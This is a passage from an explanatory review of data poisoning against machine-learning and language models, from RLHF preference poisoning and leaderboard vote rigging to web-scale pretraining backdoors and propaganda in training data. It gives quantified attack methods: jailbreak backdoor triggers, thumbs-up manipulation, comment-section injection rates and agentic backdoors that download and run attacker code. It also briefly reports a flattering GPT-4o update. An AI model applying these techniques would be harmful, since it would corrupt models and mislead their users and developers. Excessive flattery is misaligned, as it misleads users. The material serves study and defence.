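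They also tested two defences, and both cut the errors substantially. In the median method, the server sorts the workers on each item by their rating, splits them into a few groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. In the removal method, it removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. The removal method worked better, but the server has to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are fake. With 30 per cent fake workers in a weather dataset, the median method still left a squared error of 14.57, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees.

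### Poisoned preference ratings

The most valuable labels today are probably the ones that shape how a language model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives a score $r$ to each answer, and training makes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

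as small as possible. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 73 per cent. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model therefore applies a few thousand people's opinions to a vast number of answers that none of them ever saw.

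Redundant labelling is much less common in preference data. In a large preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, a single annotator wrote each prompt and also judged the two answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used that dataset to simulate a malicious annotator who adds a secret word to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator aims to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing the word.

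Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from about 75 per cent to 44 per cent when the secret word was present. Without the word, its accuracy did not fall even when 10 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

The finished language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5 per cent of the comparisons were bad, and models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were equally vulnerable. One likely reason is that the attacker can't write the answers the language model produces during reinforcement learning. The corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model produces one. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates bad ratings because honest annotators disagree so often. They say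 corrupting 5 per cent of the comparisons may be impractical for an attacker, though 3 per cent was enough when training went through the prompts twice or when all the poisoned conversations concerned one topic.

These numbers come from old conversations rather than live ratings, with the same prompts reused in both training stages and no checks by the developer. Later attacks also needed less poisoned data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Baumgärtner and colleagues in which 1 per cent was sometimes enough. An attacker may also want a subtler effect than a backdoor. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that reversed selected preferences to make a model's answers longer, with little effect on its alignment elsewhere.

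Theorists have begun to work out how many bad ratings an attack needs. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a 2025 proof shows that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them. Reversing existing labels is a different problem, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats it for a simplified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $d$ be the difference between the two answers' features, $z$ the model's current margin in favour of the chosen answer, and $\beta$ a constant. An honest label contributes $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))\,d$ to the gradient and a reversed label contributes $\beta\sigma(z)\,d$. The difference is

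$$\beta\sigma(z)\,d + \beta(1-\sigma(z))\,d = \beta d$$

which doesn't depend on the state of the model. An attacker can therefore calculate what each reversal will do before training starts. A defender can use the same fact to prove, for some datasets, that no choice of $K$ reversals would be enough. The result covers models whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, so it is only a rough guide to a large neural network.

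### Ratings from ordinary users

Developers train models on ratings from annotators under contract, and also on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down of anyone who uses a chatbot. Although these users can't write the chatbot's answers, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how they can still get the model trained on falsehoods. An attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever it produces the false one.

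Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 10 per cent of them malicious, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. The model picked a false claim about an invented animal 5 per cent of the time before the attack and up to 65 per cent of the time afterwards. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34 per cent to 80.7 per cent. The model's general knowledge scores hardly changed.

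The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model mostly went back to what it had known before, and even 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000 produced the false claims in only 16 per cent of answers. Insecure programming habits were the exception, appearing in 60 per cent of the model's open-ended solutions with 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to make it believe something new. They also describe the results under DPO as comparable, but the figures were 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open-ended ones, so the choice of training method seems to matter more than they allow.

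Researchers also disagree about whether honest ratings dilute malicious ones. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of bad ratings matters more than their number. Hillel and colleagues found the opposite. Their attack still succeeded 73 per cent of the time when they mixed 100 malicious ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. If they are right, having millions of honest users gives a popular chatbot little protection. But their result comes from multiple-choice questions and one small model, and the two experiments differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other.

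Ratings can also mislead training when the raters intend no harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined real chat logs and found that users often praised a model for going along with attempts to get round its safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

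### Early incidents in live systems

Spam filters were the first widely used systems that learned from the public. A typical filter used the messages its users marked to count how often each word appeared in spam and in wanted mail. From about 2004, researchers studied what would happen if spammers padded their messages with ordinary words. The padding might get a message past the existing filter without affecting its training. Or, if users marked the padded message as spam, the filter could learn to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and begin to block wanted mail.

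Most of the early demonstrations were of the first kind. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a filter called POPFile, found that only 0.04 per cent of messages padded with random words got through. He did better by sending 10,000 messages to one user, tracking which arrived, and training his own model, not the victim's, on the results. Stern, Mason and Shepherd did corrupt a filter's training in an experiment, by putting common words into the spam it learned from. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. In 2005 Lowd and Meek found that regular retraining defeated the attacks they tried, even if some of the new training data was poisoned.

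The later attacks on Gmail's filter targeted its training. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge quantities of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google's account doesn't establish how much these attempts changed the filter.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case and the least certain. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) lists Tay, which lasted only 16 hours, under data poisoning, but some of its most offensive tweets came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and never showed publicly that users' messages had changed the model's parameters. Tay shows that people will try to misuse a system that learns from them, but it is weak evidence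 that poisoning works.

### Rigged leaderboards

Public ratings also decide which models look best. On Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site fits a rating $r$ to each model so that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_b - r_a)/400}}$$

matches the votes as closely as possible. This is the same formula as in the reward model, on a different scale. A false vote here doesn't change any model's parameters, but it can mislead customers and developers about which model is better.

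Voting-based leaderboards guard against rigging by hiding which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that this protection is weak. A simple classifier that counted words could identify a chosen model's answers with over 95 per cent accuracy on suitable prompts. In a simulation on past votes, 696 rigged votes moved the second-ranked model to first place, and 3,127 did the same for the fifth. But the attacker has to wait for the chosen model to appear, so the two attacks took about 45,000 and 206,000 interactions with the site. At that volume, limits on each user and checks for bots make the attack significantly harder.

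*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that seldom has to wait for the chosen model to appear. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also raise the chosen model's rank, for example by lowering the rating of a rival just above it. In a simulation with 1.7 million past votes, an attacker who knew which models were answering and cast 20,000 new votes raised the chosen model by about ten places on average, compared with four from voting only when that model appeared. Some models gained places with only hundreds of new votes.

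Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against the models' past records, but their attack still raised the chosen model by six places or more. Chatbot Arena could also look for users with odd voting patterns, but an attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time became hard to detect and lost less than 15 per cent of the gain. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) later trained a better classifier that cut the number of interactions needed by about 19 per cent. Voting against competitors as well as for the chosen model saved a further 70 per cent or so. All these results come from simulations. When the first of these studies came out in January 2025, Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt to rig its rankings and was adding logins and further bot checks.

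### Careless workers and chatbots

Most bad labels probably come from people who have no interest in the model and just want to finish quickly and get paid. If one worker in the panel of three clicks at random, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, so the buyer pays three people and gets the accuracy of one. That is still better than the 64 per cent with a liar, because random clicks are sometimes right. Careless and confused answers do get through. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets were wrong.

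Buyers used to catch inattentive workers with simple instructions hidden among the questions, such as "select disagree below". Chatbots can follow these instructions, so a worker who pastes the questions into one will pass. Chatbot use varies widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people in the summer of 2025 and logged their typing and pasting. They suspected chatbot answers from under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific, a platform built for research, but from over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Both figures are uncertain because they could not confirm what any participant had done. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45 per cent of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open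 question, but some of them may not have used a chatbot.

The best evidence on how often workers use ChatGPT for their submissions comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They collected donated chat histories from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT every week, and matched these against 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1 per cent of all submissions were assisted, and the rate had not risen in over three years. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions, so a platform that could identify those workers would remove most of the problem.

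That 1 per cent may be too low, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. Or it may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users. It also covers only research studies on a single well-run platform, not commercial labelling. Fully automated participants also seem to be rare, except on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports an analysis in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16 per cent of responses there.

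Workers who cheat have little to lose. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 in which the instructions clearly banned AI and the researcher had made a decision on payment. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, says that the company's newer bot checks were 100 per cent accurate in internal testing, but those checks look for non-human behaviour, and a person who reads a chatbot's answer and clicks on it is behaving like a human. Prolific's detector for chatbot text covers only free-text answers. About half of the assisted submissions involved multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed formats, which make up most labelling.

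Chatbot use also undermines redundant labelling, which depends on workers making different mistakes. If two out of three workers copy from the same chatbot, the majority label is the chatbot's answer, even when it is wrong. Dawid and Skene's method makes this worse because it treats agreement between workers as a sign of accuracy. The two who copied would always agree with each other, so the method would rate them as more accurate than the worker who did the task.

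## How can a stranger poison a model through the open web, and how much text does it take?

Developers choose their raters and can dismiss them, but they don't choose who writes the web, so a stranger can try to poison a language model without dealing with its developer. The stranger has to get text into the training set, and enough of it to change what the model does. For years researchers studied how much was enough and assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noted that hundreds of papers had made this assumption and checked whether it was realistic.

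### Changing a page after the check, or just before the copy

Carlini and colleagues found two weaknesses. One affects picture datasets, many of which are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the pictures take up too much space or belong to other people. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the pictures themselves, and whoever controls an address at that point can supply a different picture from the one the dataset's compilers saw. They call this split-view poisoning. An attacker doesn't have to break into anything, since domain names lapse when their owners stop paying and anyone can then register them.

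In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, 0.71 per cent of the pictures were on lapsed domains. An attacker could have taken over 0.01 per cent of the list, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Some attacks need far fewer. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, left the captions alone, and trained an image model on the result. Their attempts to make the model mislabel one chosen picture worked 60 per cent of the time, and their attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

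Split-view poisoning only reaches people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, the researchers registered six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and answered every request with an error message. Over six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other weakness affects websites that anyone can edit. Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, often within minutes. But developers train on snapshots, complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a bad edit is live when the copying program reaches the page, it stays in that snapshot. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have edited a page shortly before its turn. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of past edits, without making any themselves, that 6.5 per cent of edits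 timed this way would have got into the English snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 per cent, and the highest figure was 25.3 per cent. Bans and limits on editing would lower these numbers in practice.

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began to publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that download software can discard any picture that has changed. This check also discards pictures with harmless changes. In one dataset from 2018, 1.8 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online in 2023 no longer matched, presumably mostly because somebody had resized or recompressed them. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot until editors had reviewed the latest changes.

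They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. The only one they found belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements, so nobody seems to have used this attack on those datasets. Their remedies do little for Common Crawl, the archive that supplies most of the text in open training sets, because its pages have no trusted original to be compared with and no editor reviews them.

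### Writing in other people's comment sections

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a stranger could also add text to ordinary websites. Many sites let visitors comment, and a crawler, the program that copies web pages, collects the comments along with the article.

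Graf and colleagues split the route from the comment box to the training set into stages and multiplied the chances of getting through each one:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages that Common Crawl collected in December 2025. To estimate the later stages without defacing real websites, they replaced the comments in stored copies of pages with their own questions and answers, then ran the pages through the public software behind Dolma 3.

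| Stage | Share that gets through | Left out of 100,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the plain text | 71.9% | 2,440 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 700 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 280 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 130 |

The last three stages let through 5.5 per cent, so the overall survival rate is $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$, or 0.13 per cent. Most of the losses have little to do with the comment, because the filters evaluate the page as a whole. Pages with their original comments survived the last three stages only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, but this did not significantly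 improve survival.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who commented on every page that has comments could reach at most 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl, which they point out is more documents than Wikipedia contains. In a larger count of pages with comments, only 84,429 out of 372,883 had a form that visitors could use without an account, so an attacker who relied on those forms would reach about 0.03 per cent of documents at most. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves, with default settings, so their estimate leaves out moderators and spam filters. It also relies on the filters of a single training set, and the leading laboratories don't publish theirs.

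Advertisements turned out to be useless for planting poisoned text, even though anyone can pay to place one on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser would fetch any advertisements, and Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled up, but usually inside a sealed frame that the text extraction couldn't read. None of the text it could read came from an advertiser.

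Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. This protects fairly well against strange-looking poison but poorly against false claims in fluent English. When Graf and colleagues tested it, strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of the rewritten documents, compared with 65.3 per cent for fluent claims that one company was better than another. Poison designed to unlock harmful answers kept its harmful content 70 per cent of the time but its trigger only 6.7 per cent of the time, and without the trigger there is no backdoor.

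### Why 250 documents were enough

Until recently, researchers measured poison as a share of the training set. Earlier experiments had used 0.1 per cent, which is 260 million tokens for a model that trains on 260 billion. If attacks needed that share, they would become harder as training sets grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

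Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test the backdoor, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so a perplexity of 200 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough for the text to be visibly degraded.

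With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{13 \times 10^9 \times 20} = \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text, but the extra text made almost no difference to the attack.

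This may be partly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The trigger probably matters too. If the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, the clean documents, however many there are, contain no examples to counteract what the model learned about it.

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its training from a saved halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

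It also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training on example conversations. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed. They repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. There the language-switching backdoor passed 80 per cent success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. For $\beta$ poisoned examples out of $n$, they fitted the success rate with

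$$\text{success} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

On this curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five poisoned examples to the number needed for a given success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the curve summarizes their data but is weak evidence beyond it. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate they tried and 20 at the highest.

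Graf and colleagues' training runs suggest that the amount of poisoned text also matters more than its share of the training data when the poison reads like ordinary opinion. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a statement a higher probability when it favoured the attacker's company than when it favoured the rival. A 65-million-parameter model that saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens moved 9.5 percentage points towards the attacker's choice. A 709-million-parameter model that saw about 280,000 moved 11.1 points, although it had trained on eleven times as much clean text.

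### From 250 documents to 190,000 pages

The two halves can now be joined. If 0.13 per cent of attempts end up in the training set, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents there has to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. Graf and colleagues themselves give a range of 100,000 to a million, and consider it feasible for someone with software that posts comments automatically. Spammers have worked at that scale for years.

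The figure of 190,000 could be too high or too low. Most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker can skip them. If the attacker posts only on pages with comments, 250 successes would take about $250 / (0.719 \times 0.055) \approx 6{,}300$ posts. But this assumes that the crawler visits each page after the comment appears and before a moderator deletes it.

An attacker may need more comments because each one is short. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 47 tokens. If poisoning a model takes a certain number of poisoned tokens rather than poisoned documents, the attacker needs nearly 9,000 comments in the training set, and therefore about 7 million pages. Nobody has tested which of the two matters. Graf and colleagues also measured how often sensible questions and answers get past the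 filters, while Souly and colleagues' documents consisted largely of random tokens. A comment containing several hundred random tokens would look odd to any moderator, and rewriting would almost certainly destroy it.

A patient attacker could plausibly get 250 short, readable comments into a training set, but nobody has shown that they would affect the model.

### What tuning removes

The gibberish backdoor also does limited harm. A user would have to type the trigger, and would then see obvious nonsense. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it further on example conversations and human preferences, and a backdoor has to survive that training to be useful to an attacker.

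Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly. It still worked some of the time after at least 1,700 more steps, and how fast it faded depended on how the researchers had spread the poison, for reasons they couldn't explain. Training aimed at the backdoor worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. The backdoor almost disappeared in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent.

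That test favours the defender, because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write such examples, unless the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse anyway. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Yiming Zhang and others that fit this reasoning. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, backdoors that produced gibberish survived tuning, while most of those that produced harmful answers did not.

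Graf and colleagues' results are more reassuring. They tuned their models on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no poison. Before tuning, poison that made up 0.1 per cent of the training text moved the smallest model by 18.6 points and the largest by 19.0. After tuning, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, and in the largest it left no effect from passages written as plain text, without question-and-answer labels. If this trend continued up to the size of a commercial chatbot, opinions planted by commenters would hardly matter, but the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

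### A backdoor in an agent

In October 2026 Hu, Hu and colleagues, including several researchers from Anthropic, published *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

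The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then turned each model into an agent through three stages of training without poison: example conversations, human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable answers. They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent, for example on a web page it reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on a company's own machines without the attacker's help.

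They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were imitation chat logs in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command. Declarations were technical documents that mentioned the link between trigger and command as an established fact. Demonstrations barely worked. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on demonstrations issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 3.2 per cent of prompts. With declarations, that figure rose to 92.7 per cent, and the agent issued the command in 50.9 per cent of individual tries. Declarations are also harder to filter because they look like ordinary technical text.

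Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor. Before tuning, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3. The finished agents almost never issued the command without the trigger.

The first stage of tuning, on example conversations, strengthened this backdoor, and the two later stages changed it little. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 30.2 per cent of the file-path prompts straight after pretraining and on 92 per cent after the first stage. Hu and colleagues explain that the model learned from the conversations the format in which an agent acts, so it could then apply what it had learned from the poisoned documents.

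Larger models were also more vulnerable, the reverse of what Graf and colleagues found. With the file-path trigger, the rates after all three stages were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest. All three models were trained on the same text, so the difference comes from size alone, although the middle figure averages three runs that ranged from 24 to 84 per cent. Perhaps tuning overwrites a preference between car makers because it changes how the model answers everyday questions, but leaves a link between a file path and a command intact because it covers nothing similar. That can't be the whole explanation, since the demonstrations used the same triggers and mostly failed.

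The amount of poison needed makes this less alarming. A share of 0.1 per cent came to roughly 500,000 documents, and at Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many into the training set. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, and the figures below are for the 4-billion-parameter agent with poison written as declarations.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Trigger | Prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries |
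|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 100 million | File path | 92.7% |
| About 500,000 | 100 million | Rare string | 10.5% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 250 | 50,000 | File path | 0% |

The backdoor survived with 2,500 documents, as Hu and colleagues emphasise, but 1.4 per cent in 32 tries works out at 0.07 per cent per try, and the result comes from a single training run. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered all three sizes. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one very simple backdoor, with no tuning afterwards. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, though, so their 250 contained only about an eighth as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250. But their 2,500 documents contained slightly more tokens than Souly and colleagues' 250 and still had almost no effect.

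An attacker can't test thousands of commands on a model before its developer trains it. But a popular agent handles millions of tasks, so an attack that works on only 0.07 per cent of the tasks containing a trigger might still be worthwhile. Hu and colleagues expect larger models than theirs to be at least as vulnerable, but they base this on only three model sizes, all far smaller than the agents people use.

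### Activists who poison on purpose

The Poison Fountain project, which began in January 2026, openly tries to poison models by asking website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to an endless supply of bad training data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

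Landymore reports that nobody knows how many site owners will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter out the bad code. Even if much of it gets through, the 250-document result doesn't apply. A backdoor depends on a trigger that the model has no other information about, whereas faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the training set. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models can tolerate a lot of accidental rubbish. Bugs written to look like good code may do more damage than random noise, but developers can run code to check whether it works, which they can't do with prose.

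TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The most likely victims are universities and small developers that train on public archives and can't afford elaborate filters, rather than the large companies the activists are targeting.

A Reddit group called r/poison attracted 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) credits such groups with once getting a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into an AI search summary on DuckDuckGo, a search engine. This differs from poisoning a model's training data. The model writes the summary from current search results, so a false page can affect it as soon as the search engine lists the page, without changing any of the model's parameters. The error goes away when the search stops returning the page.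 The rabies story is therefore not evidence that anyone has damaged a trained model.

### Propaganda sites, in search results and in training data

Reports about state propaganda often blur the same distinction. The Pravda network's pro-Kremlin websites republish Russian state media and similar sources in enormous quantities. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covered the report under a headline about training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about "retrieved data", which chatbots find when they search.

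*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in a Harvard journal on misinformation, disputes NewsGuard's figure of 33 per cent. It criticises NewsGuard for publishing neither its full set of questions nor its scoring method, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as false. In April 2025 the auditors asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. Nearly all the citations came in answer to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories reputable outlets had not covered. The auditors conclude that chatbots cite such sites when good information is missing, which they call a data void, and that there is little sign of deliberate manipulation.

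The low numbers are useful, but that conclusion goes too far. The two explanations can both be true, because flooding the web with stories that nobody else covers is a good way to exploit a data void, and the auditors admit that someone can create a void on purpose. These chatbots could also search the web, so neither NewsGuard's figures nor the audit can show what the models had learned in training.

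The most direct evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The lab found 37 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly crawl, but far more than 250. To test whether propaganda gets from the archive into a model, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. They used the version without chat tuning, which simply predicts the next words.

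The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster. But it could not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or they may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise them. Many pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge were archived without their text, which loads after the crawler has saved the page.

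DFRLab could not test the Pravda network itself because most of its pages appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends. The RT result shows that a model can memorise state propaganda, but not that the model treats the story as true or that a chatbot built on it would repeat the story to someone who asked about laboratories in Ukraine. In experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues, ordinary tuning removed much of the poison's effect. This suggests that, for some kinds of poison, DFRLab is wrong that the only remedy is to retrain the model from scratch.

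State media can also reach models simply by publishing a lot. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a widely used training set made from Common Crawl. Among those in English, the share from outlets whose editorial line a government controls rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. State media make up the largest share of web data in languages with little other text online. In Uyghur, they account for 17.8 per cent. A filter that looks for gibberish, strange triggers or planted comments would let these articles through because they are genuine articles.

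## Can poisoned data be screened out?

A developer can defend against poisoned data before training by controlling which data gets in, during training by limiting the influence of any one item, or after training by testing and repairing the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that the options depend on what the developer controls. A company that buys a finished model can't filter its training data, and one that pays someone else to do the training can't change the method. The researchers also warn that most defences stop only one kind of attack.

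### Recording where data came from

The simplest precaution is to record who supplied each item, when, and what has happened to it since. Cinà and colleagues recommend borrowing two practices from ordinary computer security, which are letting only trusted people change the training data and logging every change. A log doesn't prevent an attack, but once an attack is discovered, the developer can use the log to find everything else the same contributor supplied.

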